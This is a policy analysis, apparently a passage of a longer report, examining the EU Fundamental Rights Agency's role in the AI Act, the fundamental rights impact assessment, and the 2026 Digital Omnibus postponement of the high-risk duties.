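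Pollicino and Monti identify five areas in which the Act agrees with FRA's research: its basis in fundamental rights, its restrictions on biometric identification, its stricter duties for higher risks, the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) and human oversight. They conclude that FRA contributed to the Act indirectly but substantively. Yet they found almost no mention of the agency in the Parliament's plenary debates on the Act. They attribute this to FRA's advisory role, in which it supplies evidence to people who prepare legislation and takes little part in political argument.

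That is a reasonable explanation for the silence, but the overlap between FRA's recommendations and the Act does not show that FRA influenced it. In February 2020, ten months before FRA published its study of AI users, the Commission had already proposed binding requirements for high-risk AI, including human oversight. In October 2020, every member state except Poland supported the Council presidency's conclusions on applying the Charter to AI. The expert group on which Goodey sat had recommended a FRIA in its voluntary guidelines of 2019. Equality bodies, human rights institutions and campaign groups, including EDRi in its *European Commission adoption consultation* (2021), were also pressing for a law based on fundamental rights. Legislators would have heard most of FRA's demands even if the agency had published nothing.

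The case for FRA's influence is stronger on biometrics than on the FRIA. FRA published a study of police facial recognition in 2019, before the Commission set out its plans, and Pollicino and Monti found that the Parliament's research service used FRA's work to describe the risks. The Commission knew that FRA wanted the FRIA but left it out, and the Parliament added it two years later. Members may have relied on FRA's research, but they could also draw on other advocates.

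Unlike most of those advocates, FRA had evidence from organisations using AI. It found that these organisations rarely considered rights beyond data protection, and others took up this finding. For instance, *The challenges of AI Human Rights Impact Assessments* (2021), a session description for the UN's Internet Governance Forum, cited it as a reason to work out how to structure such assessments. FRA probably made the FRIA easier to defend, although its supporters might have won without FRA's help. There seems to be no public record of Goodey's own part in the negotiations.

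Article 67(5) of the AI Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 67*, makes "The Fundamental Rights Agency" a permanent member of the advisory forum. The forum, which was not in the Commission's original bill, advises the Commission and the board of member states' representatives that helps to apply the Act. Pollicino and Monti mistakenly write that the Act does not explicitly cite FRA, and so understate the agency's formal recognition.

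A permanent seat on the advisory forum gives FRA a continuing role in how the Act works, but it does not prove that the agency shaped any other article. The seat also carries limited power, since the forum provides opinions when the Commission or the board asks for them, according to the European Commission's *AI Advisory Forum*. The other four permanent members are three standards organisations and the EU's cybersecurity agency. FRA (2026) counts a further 174 members, who serve two-year terms.

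## Putting the rights safeguards into practice, 2024 to 2026

Most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them less than a week before that date. By December 2026, the Act had not required any organisation to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), so nobody knows from experience whether the safeguards FRA requested are effective. There is evidence, however, on how ready organisations and supervisors are.

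### What organisations assessed before the duties applied

Between summer 2024 and early 2025, FRA's researchers held 38 interviews with experts and organisations that develop or use AI likely to count as high-risk. The systems were in use in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain or Sweden, in five fields: asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits. One kind helped decide who was eligible for a disability pension, and another assessed how well children read. The researchers also spoke to 18 members of the public. FRA published the results in *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* on 4 December 2025.

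None of the providers or deployers assessed fundamental rights in a structured way. They mostly looked at data protection, technical matters and legal or business risks, and some investigated bias. They often overlooked the rights most relevant to their own field. Nobody in education mentioned the right to education, and nobody in law enforcement mentioned the presumption of innocence. If a program underrates a child's reading, a school may put the child in a slower class. That affects the child's education even if the program handles the data lawfully and is equally inaccurate for every group of children.

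Interviewees relied heavily on human oversight to prevent harm. FRA pointed out that the people overseeing a system can also be biased, or can trust the system too much. An official who receives a benefit claim already marked "high risk of fraud" is unlikely to ignore that label when reading it. FRA also found few proven measures that organisations could copy.

According to FRA, awareness of discrimination had grown since its 2020 study, although this did not necessarily lead to better assessments. The comparison is weak because only the Netherlands and Spain were in both studies, and the earlier one included targeted advertising, which is not among the five fields FRA chose in 2025. The difference may be due to which people FRA interviewed.

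The study also cannot show that the Act's impact assessment fails, because the interviewees had no duty to do one and no official template to follow. It is best read as a baseline for a later study. Several interviewees expected the Act to help by making them assess risks better and by holding their competitors to the same rules.

### Disagreement over which systems the Act covers

Most of these duties apply only to systems that meet the Act's definition of AI and count as high-risk. Interviewees were unsure about both criteria.

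Some thought the AI Act's definition of AI might leave out simpler methods such as logistic regression, which can estimate the probability that a claim is fraudulent from a weighted sum of facts about it. The Commission issued guidelines on the definition in 2025. FRA considers them still open to interpretation and continues to want a broad reading, partly because simple systems can perform as well as complex ones.

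FRA is more worried about the exemption from high-risk status, known as the filter. A provider can decide for itself that a system in a sensitive field is not high-risk, for instance because it performs only "a preparatory task". FRA gives the example of software that assesses an asylum seeker's language to help establish their country of origin. A provider might call this preparatory, since an official makes the decision. But if the software is wrong and the official does not catch the error, a person with a good claim may be refused asylum.

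In some cases, interviewees who worked with the same system classified it differently. FRA also cites a 2023 study in which Applied AI in Munich rated 18% of more than 100 business systems as high-risk and could not classify 40%. That study came out before legislators added the filter.

FRA asked the Commission to interpret the filter narrowly and monitor its use. If providers abuse it, FRA said, the Commission should consider using its power under the Act to delete some of the conditions for exemption. The Commission has since issued draft guidelines on classification, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

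### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025, two weeks before FRA published its study, the Commission proposed to amend the AI Act through a "Digital Omnibus". Negotiators agreed a text on 7 May 2026. The European Parliament (2026) adopted it on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Garrigues.

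The legislators' main reason for the delay was that the EU was not ready. The technical standards that providers would use to comply were late, and so were many of the national authorities that would enforce the rules. The legislators thought keeping the original date would have raised costs significantly without good reason. The Commission also presented the package as a way to make Europe more competitive. Both institutions maintained that it would not reduce the protection of rights.

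The argument about standards makes sense for software companies, which would otherwise have to guess how regulators will judge their testing. It is weaker for the fundamental rights impact assessment. A benefits office doesn't need an engineering standard to ask what will happen to a family if its payments stop. But it does need information about the software's limits and errors, and the company's duty to supply that information is one of those postponed.

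EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper with eight other organisations including Amnesty International, argued that the EU should have dealt with the delays through guidance and properly funded authorities. It also accused the Commission of relying on "reality check" discussions with industry without a robust impact assessment.

FRA was more restrained. In its press release on the study, FRA (2025) quoted its director, Sirpa Rautio: "Simplifying regulation is welcome, but not at the expense of fundamental rights". In the study, FRA asked for any simplification to rest on evidence and leave existing protection intact, and it used the foreword to urge governments and companies to prepare for the duties regardless of any delay. FRA finished the study before the Commission made its proposal, so the findings do not directly address the proposal. The preamble to the new Regulation mentions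 opinions from the European Central Bank, two EU advisory committees and the data protection authorities, but none from FRA, which would have needed an invitation to give one.

The main dates are now as follows.

| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties, including the FRIA, for sensitive uses such as hiring, policing and benefits | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
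| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |
| Complaints, explanations and access to documents for rights bodies | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |

The postponement will last longer than sixteen months for some people, because the Act largely exempts systems that are already on the market when the duties begin. If a company sells the first copy of a recruitment program in November 2027, it can keep selling copies for years without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. EDRi warns that this encourages companies to release systems before the deadline. A benefits office that installs its fraud-scoring program before December 2027 has until August 2030 to comply.

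The rights to complain and to receive an explanation have formally applied since August 2026, but for now they are of limited use. People can already complain about practices that the Act bans, such as social scoring. But the right to an explanation covers decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. The benefits office could argue that its program is not yet legally high-risk, and later that, as an older system, it has until 2030 to comply. Its duty to tell claimants about the program is also postponed. In the meantime, claimants depend mainly on data protection, equality and administrative law.

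Not every change weakens the safeguards. The Omnibus lets the benefits office, as well as the software company, use sensitive data to look for bias when this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. EDRi fears that using sensitive data in AI will become routine as a result. The risk is real, but the office can hardly test for ethnic bias without such data. The greater weakness is that the new permission does not require the office to check for bias.

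The legislators also kept the requirement that providers register their use of the filter in a public database, which the Commission had planned to drop. FRA had wanted authorities to use these entries to detect abuse. But providers no longer have to include their reasons or list the countries where they sell the system, which makes the entries less useful for that purpose. Authorities can still ask for a provider's full assessment, but they have to know which assessments to ask for.

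### Can the impact assessment become a form-filling exercise?

Under the Omnibus, where a data protection impact assessment already meets one of the FRIA's requirements, the deployer may refer to the relevant section or copy it into the FRIA. The Omnibus did not change which organisations must complete a FRIA or what it must contain.

This saves work, and EDRi accepts it where the two assessments cover the same point. But EDRi worries that organisations will refer to the data protection assessment for everything and never do the rest. It argues that most organisations concentrate on data security in those assessments. The assessments may also miss harm unrelated to personal data, such as harm caused by automation itself.

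Suppose the benefits office's data protection assessment identifies hackers as the main risk and encryption as the remedy. The fundamental rights impact assessment must describe how the system may harm particular groups of claimants, so the office would be breaking the law if it only referred to the paragraph on encryption. But the market surveillance authority receives the results without having to approve them, and the office may never be told of the breach unless somebody at the authority reads them closely.

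Much therefore depends on the official template, a questionnaire that the Act requires the Commission's AI Office to develop. In *Privacy Symposium Conference 2026*, a speech given in Venice in April, Rautio (2026) said that FRA was helping to draft it. In June, EDRi still described the template as forthcoming. The Omnibus requires it to allow references to the data protection assessment.

FRA wants the guidance to always cover privacy, discrimination and access to remedies, and to explain the other rights at stake in each field with practical examples. Some of its interviewees had asked for templates and training. Rautio added that legal, technical and social experts should work on the assessments, and that organisations should consult the people affected and groups that represent them. The Act does not require this consultation. Without it, the benefits office might never learn that claimants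 with poor eyesight are losing their payments because they cannot read its letters about fraud checks and so do not reply.

A small town is unlikely to employ three kinds of expert, so it will need a detailed template. But the more detailed the template is, the easier it is to fill in without thinking, especially if the AI Office turns it into an automated tool, as the Act envisages. Questions about local facts would help, such as how many of the town's claimants wrongly lost payments last year, because an office can't copy the answers from another town as it could a general statement about fairness.

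### FRA's place in standard-setting

In January 2026 FRA signed an agreement with CEN and CENELEC, two of the European organisations that write technical standards. The agreement runs for an initial three years, with a yearly review, and allows FRA to take part in discussions and submit contributions to the joint committee writing standards for the AI Act. FRA had joined the committee by April, according to Rautio.

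The work is technical, but it may give FRA more practical influence than another report would. Providers must manage risks to fundamental rights, and the standards will specify how. A company that follows the official standards is legally presumed to comply with the duties they cover. Because the standards were late, FRA could join while the committee was still writing them.

Its role is only advisory, though, and a standard cannot settle every legal question. A standard can specify how a company should measure the difference in error rates between women and men, but whether that difference is lawful depends on what the system is for, how serious the mistakes are and whether a fairer method exists.

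### Are the oversight bodies ready?

The interviews led FRA to repeat its call for well-funded independent oversight. The researchers had not asked about oversight, but some interviewees and members of the public raised it. The case for it rests mostly on the other answers, because if people misclassify their own systems and overlook the rights at stake, someone else has to catch those mistakes.

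The Omnibus makes this harder because an equality body can no longer use Article 77 to request documents directly from the benefits office or the software company. It must instead ask the market surveillance authority, which has to obtain the documents if necessary and hand them over without undue delay. The equality body keeps any power it has under other laws to demand documents directly.

The legislators described the change as a way to strengthen cooperation, and it gives the two authorities a mutual duty to help each other. A small equality body may welcome having a better-equipped authority seek documents from a reluctant company. EDRi expects delays and weaker independent oversight, particularly of policing and migration systems. In those fields, the market surveillance authority will generally be the data protection authority, which at least knows rights law. For an ordinary benefits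 system, it may be an authority with little experience of discrimination. The legislators postponed the high-risk duties partly because national authorities were set up late, and equality bodies now depend on those same authorities for documents.

The other problem is that, according to Rautio, many Article 77 bodies must take on the role without additional staff or funding, often in countries where several authorities share responsibility. FRA had already found in a 2024 study that some data protection authorities were short of resources, partly because of new duties such as those under the AI Act. Rautio planned to bring many of the Article 77 bodies together at FRA's offices in Vienna in autumn 2026 to discuss how to carry out the role.

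Some of these bodies are also under political pressure. The Commission's annual report on how the Charter is applied, published on 3 December 2026, examined national human rights institutions, equality bodies and ombudsman institutions. The Brussels Times' *Fundamental rights bodies face rising threats as EU calls for urgent reforms* (2026) reports that about a fifth of them described difficulties such as changes in the law that affect their independence, or intimidation and online attacks against their leaders. The Commission called for reliable resources, technical expertise and legal safeguards.

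That figure is not specific to AI, and the bodies in the Commission's report may not be the same ones each government has listed under Article 77. But a body that investigates a government's benefits software may depend on that government for its budget and legal mandate. If it fears losing either, it may hesitate to ask for the documents.
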